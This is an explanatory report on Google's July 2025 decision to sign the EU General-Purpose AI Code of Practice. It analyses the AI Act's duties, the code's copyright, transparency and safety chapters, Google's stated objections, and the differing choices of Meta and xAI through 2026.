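# Google's July 2025 decision to sign the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

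## What did Google agree to in July 2025?

On 30 July 2025, Google announced that it would sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for companies that build AI models with many uses, such as Google's Gemini. The code is based on a binding law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), whose duties for such models began to apply on 2 August. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the decision in an eight-sentence post, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, which also complained about both the code and the law.

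Google could have declined to sign the code, but the AI Act would still have applied to it unless it kept its models off the European market. Most of what the signature means follows from that difference.

### The duties in the law

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. One part covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes these as models that learn from large quantities of data and can handle many distinct tasks. Under the law, a company that puts such a model on the market is a provider.

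The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for every provider. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises GPAI providers. It must give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, with allowance for trade secrets. It must have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting rights reservations, which are machine-readable refusals by rightsholders to let their content be mined for AI training. Finally, it must publish a summary of the content it trained the model on. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is among the most powerful.

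The Act sets additional obligations for providers of the most powerful models, which it calls "models with systemic risk". The European Commission presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, according to the text of Article 51 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

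The code exists to answer the practical questions this leaves open for engineers, such as how detailed the documentation must be and which signals from a website count as a refusal.

### What is in the code, and who wrote it

Digital Policy Alert counts twelve commitments in the code, and Marcelin and Apraxine count 40 measures that are more specific. The commitments and measures are spread very unevenly over three chapters, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises.

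The transparency chapter has one commitment with three measures. A signatory fills in a standard form for each model before releasing it in the EU, keeps the form for at least ten years, and gives downstream developers the information they need within 14 days of a request. The copyright chapter has one commitment with five measures: write a copyright policy, crawl only lawfully accessible content, obey rights reservations such as those in robots.txt (a file that lists what crawlers may fetch from a website), safeguard against infringing outputs, and give rightsholders a way to complain.

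The remaining ten commitments and 32 measures are in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework that sets out how it will measure such risks and what level it will accept. It proceeds with a model only if the risks are within that level. Before release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report on the risks it found and the measures it took. It also reports serious incidents by tight deadlines, such as two days when critical infrastructure is affected.

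The code does not cover one of the four general duties, which is to publish a summary of training content. The Commission issued a separate template for that summary, and providers must publish one whether or not they sign the code.

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code, and they began in July 2024. Its selection criteria included the absence of financial interests, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The process had more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders' groups and member states, and the experts worked through over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. According to the European Commission, model providers also had their own workshops, where they could discuss the text directly with the chairs. Google therefore had a real chance to influence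 the document it signed, and Walker's post thanked the EU for the opportunity to comment.

The fourth and final version of the code came out on 10 July 2025, after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May. In the meantime, European companies had called for a pause in the Act itself, and Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025) reported pressure from the United States and industry to delay enforcement. The Commission refused to move the legal deadlines.

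The European Commission and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, formally endorsed the code on 1 August 2025, two days after Google's announcement. They found it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission had promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to publish a list of signatories on 1 August, which explains the timing of Google's post.

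### What a signature does

A provider that signs the code signals that it intends to follow it, and may then cite it as evidence of compliance with Articles 53 and 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means and explain why they are enough, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way to show compliance with the duties in that chapter.

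The Commission says signing the code brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the added certainty is limited. Signatories do not get the formal "presumption of conformity" that the AI Act reserves for providers that follow European harmonised standards, which did not yet exist for these models. The copyright chapter does not protect them from copyright suits, because national courts and the EU's Court of Justice decide what copyright law requires. A signatory that breaks the Act can still be penalised under it.

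Signatories can withdraw at any time, and if the AI Office updates the code, they can choose whether to sign the new version.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to any new model placed on the EU market. The European Commission says its enforcement powers, which include fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025, including older versions of Gemini, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every measure as acting in good faith. This promise had limited value because the Commission could not issue fines under these rules during that year. The offer to cooperate closely with signatories so that their new models could reach the market without delay probably mattered more to Google, given its release schedule.

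### Walker's post, sentence by sentence

In its post, Google said it would "join several other companies, including U.S. model providers," in signing the code. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) named OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral among them, and reported that Google was signing without opting out of any measure. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that Google signed all three chapters. Its list of signatories shows Elon Musk's xAI separately, as having signed one chapter, and omits Meta, which had refused to sign.

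Walker then expressed hope that the code "as applied" would promote Europeans' access to "secure, first-rate AI tools as they become available". The words "as applied" make his approval conditional, since he was judging the text before it was known how the AI Office would use it. He also called prompt and widespread deployment important, and put the economic gain for Europe at 8%.

In the fifth sentence, Walker wrote that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than the early drafts did, but that Google remained concerned that "the AI Act and Code" could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Part of this concern was irrelevant to the decision to sign, since the Act would bind Google either way. Walker then wrote that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets "could chill" European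 model development. He didn't cite an article of the Act or a measure of the code for any of the three.

Google ended its statement by saying it would work with the AI Office to keep the code "proportionate and responsive" to a fast-moving technology, and would be "an active voice" for a pro-innovation approach. It meant to keep lobbying as a signatory.

Google's statement does not mention systemic risk, and its only reference to safety is the word "secure". But the safety and security chapter contains four-fifths of the code's measures and would require the most of a company developing frontier models.

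### Where the 8% comes from

Walker wrote that AI could boost Europe's economy "by 8% (€1.4 trillion) annually by 2034". The figures match those in Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU* (2024), which Google commissioned. Google had already publicised the study. In *AI can boost growth and make Europe more competitive* (2024), Brittin, writing as Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave the gain as €1.2–1.4 trillion and named Google as the client. The study carries a disclaimer that Google does not endorse any of its estimates.

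The consultants borrowed their method from economists at Goldman Sachs. They took 39 kinds of work activity from an American database of occupations and estimated how much of each activity generative AI could do, assuming it could do nothing harder than level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale. They then mapped the results onto European jobs. They estimated that AI would help workers in about 61% of jobs, could largely take over 7%, and would leave 32% unaffected. In their model, the help is worth €1.0–1.1 trillion. Moving displaced workers and freed-up hours into other work adds €300–350 billion, minus €50–100 billion because some of the new jobs would be less productive.

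"Annually" is ambiguous here. The estimate is that EU output in the tenth year would be about 8% higher than it would otherwise have been, not that it would grow by 8% every year. The consultants estimated that the effect on yearly productivity growth would peak at 1.4 percentage points. Walker also chose the top of the range. In a follow-up made in partnership with Google a year after the first study, Implement Consulting Group (2025) restated the same 8% as €1.2 trillion, the bottom of the range.

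The 8% gain assumes that AI is widely adopted within ten years and that displaced workers find new jobs. If those workers don't find jobs, the gain drops to 5%. It drops to 2% if adoption comes five years late, and rises to 10% if AI is more powerful than expected. The consultants also warned that existing forecasts may already include some of the gain, because they assume some growth from new technology.

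The 2% scenario gives some support to Walker's sentence about prompt deployment. But it describes a five-year delay across the whole economy from any cause, and regulation is only one of those the consultants discussed. They also did their work between November 2023 and May 2024, before the experts had begun to draft the code, so the 8% figure cannot measure the code's cost to Europe.

### From critic to signatory

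Less than six months earlier, Walker had seemed to be preparing to refuse. In a Politico interview reported in *EU rules for advanced AI are step in wrong direction, Google says* (Haeck, 2025), he called the draft code a "step in the wrong direction" for a Europe that wanted to restore its competitiveness. He objected that parts of it, on copyright and third-party model testing, went beyond its purpose, duplicated other rules or burdened the industry. He said it was "too soon to tell" whether Google would sign. Meta's chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, was attacking the same draft at the time, and Haeck treated the two companies as a joint threat to the whole project.

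In July, Google still objected to the code's treatment of copyright but no longer named third-party testing among its complaints. Walker attributed the softer tone to improvements in the text. Marcelin and Apraxine provide some outside support for this. They report that the first three drafts failed to satisfy stakeholders, and that some large technology companies welcomed the changes in the fourth while others still thought it went beyond the AI Act.

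The improvements to the code's text explain why Google could accept it, but not quite why it wanted to sign. The only positive reason Walker gave in the post was the hope of getting good AI tools to Europeans. In *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*, a report for Euronews, Kroet pointed out that signatories could expect more legal certainty and that other companies would face more inspections. This fits the Commission's own account of how it would treat the two groups. The difference in treatment looks like a strong practical incentive for a company that had to comply with the Act anyway and often releases new models. But that is an inference about Google's motives, since Walker mentioned neither inspections nor legal certainty.

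## Were Google's three warnings justified by the rules?

Walker cited no provisions, so linking a warning to a specific rule requires inference. The best clue is his February 2025 objection, reported by Haeck, to the draft code's rules on copyright and third-party testing. Google aimed its warnings at the Act as well as the code, so a warning can also be fair about the law but have little to do with the decision to sign the code.

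### Departures from EU copyright law

Under EU law, anyone who copies a protected work needs the rightsholder's consent unless an exception applies. The exception that matters for AI training is Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, which permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content to find patterns. The person copying must have lawful access to the work, and the rightsholder must not have expressly reserved the right to mine it. If a newspaper makes such a rights reservation on its website, a developer needs a licence to train on its articles.

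All of this was law before the AI Act and the code, so a "departure" would have to be something one of them added. The additions in the code's copyright chapter, published by the European Commission, are mostly procedural.

Under the first measure, signatories put their copyright policy in a single document and make particular people responsible for it. Publishing a summary is optional. The law firm Paul, Weiss called this "fairly loose" in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

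The second measure covers lawful crawling. Signatories promise not to get around paywalls and other technical barriers, which largely restates the directive's requirement that access be lawful. They also promise to keep their crawlers off websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. This goes a little further than the law, because signatories must skip even the material on those sites that would be legal to copy.

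The third measure covers rights reservations and has the most effect on what a company can train on. Signatories must use crawlers that obey robots.txt. They must also comply with other machine-readable protocols, such as metadata attached to a single image or song, if a standards body has adopted them, or if rightsholders widely use them and EU-level discussions have produced general agreement on them. Google could not know in July 2025 which other protocols would qualify. The Commission was still consulting on them in December, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

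The final text is stricter on this point than the third draft, even though Walker thought the code had improved overall. The third draft only required signatories to make "best efforts" to comply with protocols other than robots.txt. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* pointed out that the directive's duty to respect reservations is absolute. The experts dropped the softer wording, which brought the code closer to existing copyright law.

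The third measure does contain some real additions. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and give rightsholders a way to receive automatic notice of changes. Another clause, which matters especially to Google, encourages companies that also run a search engine to make sure that a website's refusal of AI training does not directly harm its place in search results. The Brussels think tank Bruegel objected to this clause in *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), arguing that it goes beyond copyright law and leaves AI systems with less information than people who use a search engine. Bruegel described the clause as an instruction, but the final text is only an encouragement, so Google could sign the chapter without promising anything about search.

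The last two measures deal with what happens after training. Signatories build technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing training content in ways that infringe copyright, and they ban infringing uses in their terms of service. They also name a contact point for rightsholders and handle complaints within a reasonable time. Mondaq's *EU's AI Code of Practice* identifies the complaints mechanism and the naming of who is responsible as the points where the code is stricter than the Act.

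None of the five measures changes which acts of copying are legal. The Act's reach beyond Europe comes closer to a "departure". Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, says that any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply with the copyright-policy duty, wherever the training took place. Copyright law normally applies only within a country's own territory, so American law decides whether copying in the United States is legal. Bruegel called the provision "very contentious" for this reason. It also gave the argument for the provision: without it, companies could train models under more liberal regimes and sell them in Europe, which would undermine the EU's rules. Defenders can add that the EU is setting conditions for selling a model in Europe, not declaring foreign copying illegal.

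The code warns signatories that they may be liable for copyright-relevant acts in a member state, so it doesn't claim that European copyright governs copying elsewhere. But its commitments on crawling have no geographical limit. If Google runs a crawler in the United States to train a model that it will also sell in Europe, the crawler has to respect European rights reservations.

xAI shared Google's objection and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as reported in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but rightsholders thought the rules were too weak. One of their complaints was about the reliance on robots.txt. A website's operator controls that file, so a musician whose songs are on someone else's platform cannot use it to refuse training. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that promotes the public domain, agreed with rightsholders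 on this and credited the experts with strengthening the duty to respect other protocols in the final version.

Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, objected that the measure on piracy covers only sites that infringe "on a commercial scale", and asked whether a site missing from the official lists would count as a piracy site at all. The crawling commitments also leave a gap, because they apply only when a signatory collects data itself or has someone collect it on its behalf. If a signatory trains on a collection that a third party had already scraped, copyright law still applies, but the code adds no commitment of its own.

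The rules partly support the copyright warning. Recital 106 extends European rights reservations further than copyright law normally would, and the code adds some procedures that are not in the 2019 copyright directive. But the recital is part of the Act, not the code. The code's additions are small, and the restriction that keeps the most data from developers comes from the directive.

### Steps that slow approvals

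No official has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its release in the EU. The AI Act's closest equivalent to an approval is the conformity assessment, which applies to high-risk AI systems and not to models such as Gemini. Walker may have had those systems in mind, since his warning also covered the Act. But he had earlier complained about third-party testing, so he more likely meant the testing and reporting a company must finish before it can approve its own launch.

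The timetable for a new Gemini-class model shows how much delay this could cause. The experts who wrote the code's safety chapter named Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model with systemic risk, so a more powerful successor would have the same duties. The main deadlines are in the European Commission's *Article 52* and *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Deadline | What Google has to do | Who receives it |
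|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that the model will pass it | Give notice that the model meets the threshold, with supporting information | The Commission |
| Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release | Confirm its safety framework | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of confirmation |
| During training | Run lighter tests at points set in the framework | No one outside Google by default |
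| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment, normally with independent external evaluators | The AI Office, through the Model Report |
| By release | Hand over the Model Report | The AI Office, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise |

Companies plan their training runs in advance, so Google would probably know well before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. In its notice to the Commission, Google may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains subject to the extra duties, but Article 52 does not require Google to wait for an answer before releasing it.

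Google also decides for itself whether the model is safe enough. The European Commission's safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, Google defines measurable risk tiers and a safety margin, and it releases the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it does not, it has committed to hold back or restrict the model, add protections and repeat the assessment. The AI Office receives Google's reasoning, but Google does not need the office's approval.

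A signatory can submit its Model Report after the launch. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report may be up to 15 business days late, as long as the signatory promptly provides an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The experts included this option to make releases easier.

Testing is more likely to cause delays. The safety chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and external evaluators should also have adequate time. Finding them may add to the delay, because the chapter's example of a sufficient search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If Google started the search only after training and then tested the model, the search and testing would take about eight weeks. If it searched during training and let internal and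 external teams test at the same time, the wait would be closer to four weeks. Google would spend some of that time on safety tests anyway.

External evaluators cannot veto a release. If Google searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can proceed without them, but it must account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. It can also skip external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk. This exemption could help with a smaller, cheaper version of Gemini, but would be little help with a new flagship.

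Frequent updates may be a greater burden than the first release. If Google deliberately changes a model, for example by training it further or giving it new tools, and the change materially undermines the earlier safety case, Google must finish a new assessment and update the report before making the change available. With some exceptions, it must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

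Bruegel called compliance with the transparency and safety chapters "easy", arguing that frontier models can fill in their own forms and run regular safety checks, so the cost would not exceed what developers already bear. This underrates the safety chapter, because a model that can draft a report still cannot act as an evaluator independent of the company that built it.

The European Commission can stop a model's release in an emergency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted a year after Walker's post, lets it order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A company does not need clearance under this power for an ordinary launch.

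The warning is wrong if "approvals" means permission from a regulator. It is more plausible as a complaint that testing and reporting could delay a launch by several weeks, although much of that delay depends on how early the company starts that work.

### Requirements that expose trade secrets

Google has to give different information to the public, to the firms that build on its models and to the AI Office. Walker did not distinguish between these recipients, but the distinction matters because a trade secret loses its value when competitors learn it.

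The training-content summary is public. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published six days before Google's announcement, sets out what the summary must contain. Providers state the amount of training data only in broad ranges. For text, the choices are under one billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), one billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. Providers do not disclose the exact mix of sources or list individual works.

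The required detail depends on the source of the data. A provider must name and link to any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets it used for a type of content, such as text or images, and describe smaller ones in general terms. For data licensed from rightsholders, it only has to confirm that it has licences and state the types of content they cover. It has to name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known. A provider that trains on its users' data must also describe the services the data came from, which is relevant to Google because it has many consumer products.

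Providers must give the most specific disclosure about web crawling. They name their crawlers, describe how they behave and give the period of collection. They also list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content scraped from them and used in training. A company that had scraped 20 million domains would list two million. Competitors could see from the list which sites a developer found worth collecting, but not how it filtered the material or how it weighted each site. Small companies list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

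The list leaves out up to 90% of the domains, so owners of small websites often cannot tell from it whether a company used their content. Providers are free to ignore the Commission's recommendation that they tell owners who ask. The Commission justified these limits as protecting trade secrets, which recital 107 of the Act mentions.

Firms that build products on a model receive more technical information. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks whether each item is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or these downstream developers. Developers learn what kinds of input the model accepts, what it is meant for and how to integrate it. They also get a general description of its architecture, for which the form recommends 20 words, and a general account of how the provider cleaned and processed its training data. They get only a range for the number of parameters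 (the values a model learns in training), such as 500 billion to one trillion. These last items could interest a competitor that is also a customer.

The AI Office can see much more precise values for the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the computing power used, each to at least two significant figures. It can also ask why the company made its main design choices. But under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, a provider hands over these parts of the form only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its work.

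The Model Report is the more serious exposure because signatories must provide it for every new model with systemic risk, without being asked. The European Commission's safety chapter requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything). Google must also describe in broad terms the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months. It may also have to summarize any new architecture it has found that materially improves capabilities or efficiency. Google's safety framework contains estimates of when it will reach the next risk tier. The regulator can learn a good deal about Google's product plans from these documents.

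Article 78 of the Act, as the European Commission restates it, requires recipients of confidential information to respect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, and to have adequate cybersecurity to protect what they receive. The Commission treats information that signatories submit under the safety chapter in the same way. Signatories may also have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but they can remove sensitive commercial information first. Legal protection cannot rule out a leak, and each additional copy of a secret gives someone another chance to steal it.

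The European Commission's 2026 regulation makes this concern stronger than it was when Walker wrote. When evaluating a model, the Commission may request the same access to its source code and weights (its parameters) that the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to turn off logging that could record what the evaluators do. Outside experts must accept confidentiality duties and follow security protocols, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them.

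The trade-secrets warning has little support if it refers to publication. The Commission kept the exact data mix and training methods out of the public summary. The main exception is the list of domains, which the Act, not the code, requires companies to publish. The warning is stronger as an objection to confidential disclosure, because the AI Office can obtain some of Google's most valuable technical information and Google has to rely on the office to keep it safe.

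## Why did Meta refuse and xAI sign only one chapter?

A day after the code came out, Google and Meta both wanted to study the text before deciding, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Meta refused to sign a week later. On 31 July 2025, the day after Google announced it would sign, xAI said it would sign one of the code's three chapters.

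### Meta's objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July. He wrote that the code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan didn't name any of these measures in the post, which Khayat (2026) quotes in *AI Act*. Walker's post was also vague, but he named the subjects that worried Google.

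Kaplan wrote more about European business. As quoted by TipRanks, he cited a letter in which 44 large companies, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act. Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML wanted a two-year delay, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. Kaplan said Meta shared these companies' concern that over-reach would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and hold back European firms that build on it.

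The letter only weakly supports Meta's decision. The companies asked for more time before the law applied, and they did so before the experts had published the final code. Refusing to sign the code did not delay the law for Meta or anyone else.

### Does the code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan complained that the code asks for more than the law does. The European Commission denies this, saying the code creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones. That is true in the sense that nobody has to sign, but a voluntary measure can still go further than the law.

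Commitment 8, in the safety and security chapter, covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The signatory must also describe the arrangement in its safety framework, give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

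Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it contains none of this and lets them decide how to organise themselves. Recital 114, in the preamble, mentions "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how they might meet that requirement. The experts turned that example into a fairly detailed management scheme. The code similarly sets a 14-day limit for informing downstream developers, although the Act sets no deadline.

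Meta's claim that the code goes "far beyond the scope" of the Act is an exaggeration, at least for these two measures. Both are more specific than the Act, but they stay on subjects it covers, and a code is meant to spell out general duties.

Commitment 8 better supports Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty. In October 2026, fifteen months after the code, the Commission published a study of how to interpret the commitment, so companies that signed in July 2025 did so without its help. Most of the analysis covers the four responsibilities, because they need the most clarification. The study examines the wording, context and purpose of the measure, and ends with a checklist for companies.

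Staying out of the code doesn't remove the uncertainty, though. A company that declines to sign has to use the Act's much shorter text to work out what "assess and mitigate" requires. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reported that lawyers at William Fry thought the final code left key questions open. On the day of Kaplan's post, the Commission issued guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. These settled some questions about the Act, but not what the code's individual measures require.

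### xAI's partial signature

xAI said in a post on X that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions over-reach. Reuters asked whether it would sign the remaining two chapters and got no reply, according to Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*.

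xAI probably wasn't trying to avoid work, since the safety and security chapter it signed is by far the most demanding. The transparency chapter mostly requires paperwork, which seems unlikely to do profound damage to innovation. However, xAI was also complaining about the Act itself, so part of its objection may concern duties that apply whether or not it signs a chapter.

EU lawmakers seem not to have expected a provider to sign only the safety chapter, as xAI did. Article 56 of the Act lets a provider whose models pose no systemic risk limit itself to the general duties on transparency and copyright, but it contains no equivalent provision for a provider that takes on only the safety part. The Commission still accepted xAI's signature.

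| Company | What it signed | What it objected to | How it must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | All three chapters | Departures from copyright law, slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets | It can rely on the code |
| Meta | Nothing | Legal uncertainty, measures beyond the Act's scope | By other adequate means for every duty |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter | Harm to innovation, over-reach on copyright | It can rely on the code for systemic risk, but needs other adequate means for transparency and copyright |

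Google and xAI had the same complaint about copyright, yet Google signed the copyright chapter and xAI did not.

xAI gained little by leaving it out, because the Act's own copyright duties still apply to it, including their reach beyond Europe. What xAI avoided were the code's own additions, such as the complaints contact for rightsholders and the promise to keep crawlers off listed piracy sites. It didn't give up much either, mainly an easier way to satisfy the AI Office.

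Which company's choice makes more sense depends on what they object to. Opting out of the chapter is the obvious response if the objection is to the code's extra procedures, but if it is to the Act's reach beyond Europe, opting out achieves nothing and Google might as well sign. Neither company was specific enough to establish which objection it had.

### The position of a company that does not sign

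Meta has the same legal duties as Google, but under the Act it must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) predicts that this will involve independent evaluations and extensive documentation, in addition to the gap analysis the Commission suggests.

A gap analysis would require Meta to address in detail a code it rejected. A Commission spokesperson responded to Meta's refusal by calling the code a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark", The Brussels Times reported, citing Politico. The spokesperson added that companies using other means risked closer scrutiny.

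The extra requests for information and model access can come at any point in a model's life, according to the European Commission, and the AI Office will typically ask for more detail, including about changes made after release. For a company that updates its models every few months, answering these requests could become regular work.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The Act provides a basis for this because it requires the Commission to consider commitments made in a code when setting a fine, and Meta has made no such commitments.

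However, companies that sign the code can still face questions from the regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole code, and by November 2026 the Commission was questioning them about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Meta also cannot count on the open-source exemption for its most powerful models. In September 2026 it launched Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model to date, without having decided whether to publish the weights. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, a frontier release falls into the systemic-risk class, so publishing the weights would not exempt the model from the documentation duties.

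### Was it better to refuse or to sign under protest?

One reason to refuse is to stay free to choose methods. The Act mostly specifies what a provider must achieve, and a company that already has its own way of testing models may not want to rearrange it around the code's evaluation periods and four risk responsibilities. A company that refuses also has fewer specific commitments it can visibly fail to meet, because it answers only for the broader wording of the law and not for each measure in the code.

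It is unclear how much this freedom was worth to Meta, because Kaplan never said which of Meta's methods the code would have ruled out. The freedom may also be temporary. Article 56 allows the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act does not specify the consequences, but on one reading every provider would then have to prove compliance by reference to the code, whether or not it had signed.

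But signing is easy to undo, and a signatory knows what the AI Office will look at first. It also gets a say in how the office applies the text. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which the European Commission says is meant to keep the application of the code coherent. One question for such a group is the meaning of Commitment 8, which was still under study in October 2026. Meta can lobby from outside, but being a signatory makes it easier for Google to keep its promise to be "an active voice".

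On balance, signing, as Google did, is the better choice for a company that intends to comply with the Act anyway. Refusing would make more sense if the company had a specific conflict with the code or wanted to put public pressure on Brussels. Kaplan's post, which cited the companies seeking a delay, reads more like an attempt to apply pressure, though he did not describe it that way.

### Who has signed since

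Some 26 companies were among the first signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories, and listed xAI separately because it had signed only one chapter. On 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission's power to fine took effect, the list was down to 21, and it was still at 21 in September.

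Eight names had gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta had been added. The Commission gives no reason for the changes on its page. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have taken them off, for instance because they did not provide general-purpose models. None of the eight is a leading developer, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all stayed. Like Meta, the major Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

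Neither Meta nor xAI had changed its position on the code by September 2026. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, planned to put an invisible watermark in text generated by its Grok models from 7 November and cited the Act as the reason, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026). The watermark relates to a different part of the Act, on marking AI output, which the two chapters xAI left unsigned do not cover.

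Meta's apparent change of position also concerns AI output. On 28 July 2026 it said it was signing the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, a separate code on marking and labelling. Google had announced its own signature four days earlier, and MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the signatories. Meta criticised the code while signing it, as Google had done with the general-purpose AI code in 2025. PPC Land (2026) reported that Meta's post warned of "additional regulatory complexity" and of labels that overwhelm people.

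PPC Land's account suggests a practical reason for the difference. A company that doesn't sign the labelling code has to justify its methods to authorities in different member states, whereas Meta only has to convince the Commission when it comes to its general-purpose models.

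## What have Google and the EU done since?

Google released Gemini 3 Pro, its first flagship model since signing the code, in November 2025, three months after the Act's duties began to apply to new models.

### What Google disclosed about Gemini's training data

When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, it described the model's training data in a few sentences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists the types of data: public datasets, pages collected by crawlers, commercially licensed content, data from users of Google's products, material from Google's own business and workforce, and AI-generated data. It doesn't name any datasets or websites or give any quantities.

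The think tank Open Future complained a month later that this fell far short of the detail in the Commission's template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) made the same criticism of OpenAI and Mistral, and said the omission was worse because all three companies had signed the code. But Google had to publish the summary whether or not it signed, so its signature made little difference here.

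Open Future suggested two reasons for the silence. The companies might have been waiting for someone else to publish first, since nobody could be fined until August 2026. Or they might not have wanted to admit that they all train on much the same public web data. If the second explanation is right, a list of scraped websites would give competitors little they don't already know, which would weaken Walker's warning about trade secrets.

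Google eventually filled in the template. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is marked version 1 and dated 2 July 2026, almost eight months after the launch and one month before fines became possible. The timing fits the first explanation but doesn't prove it.

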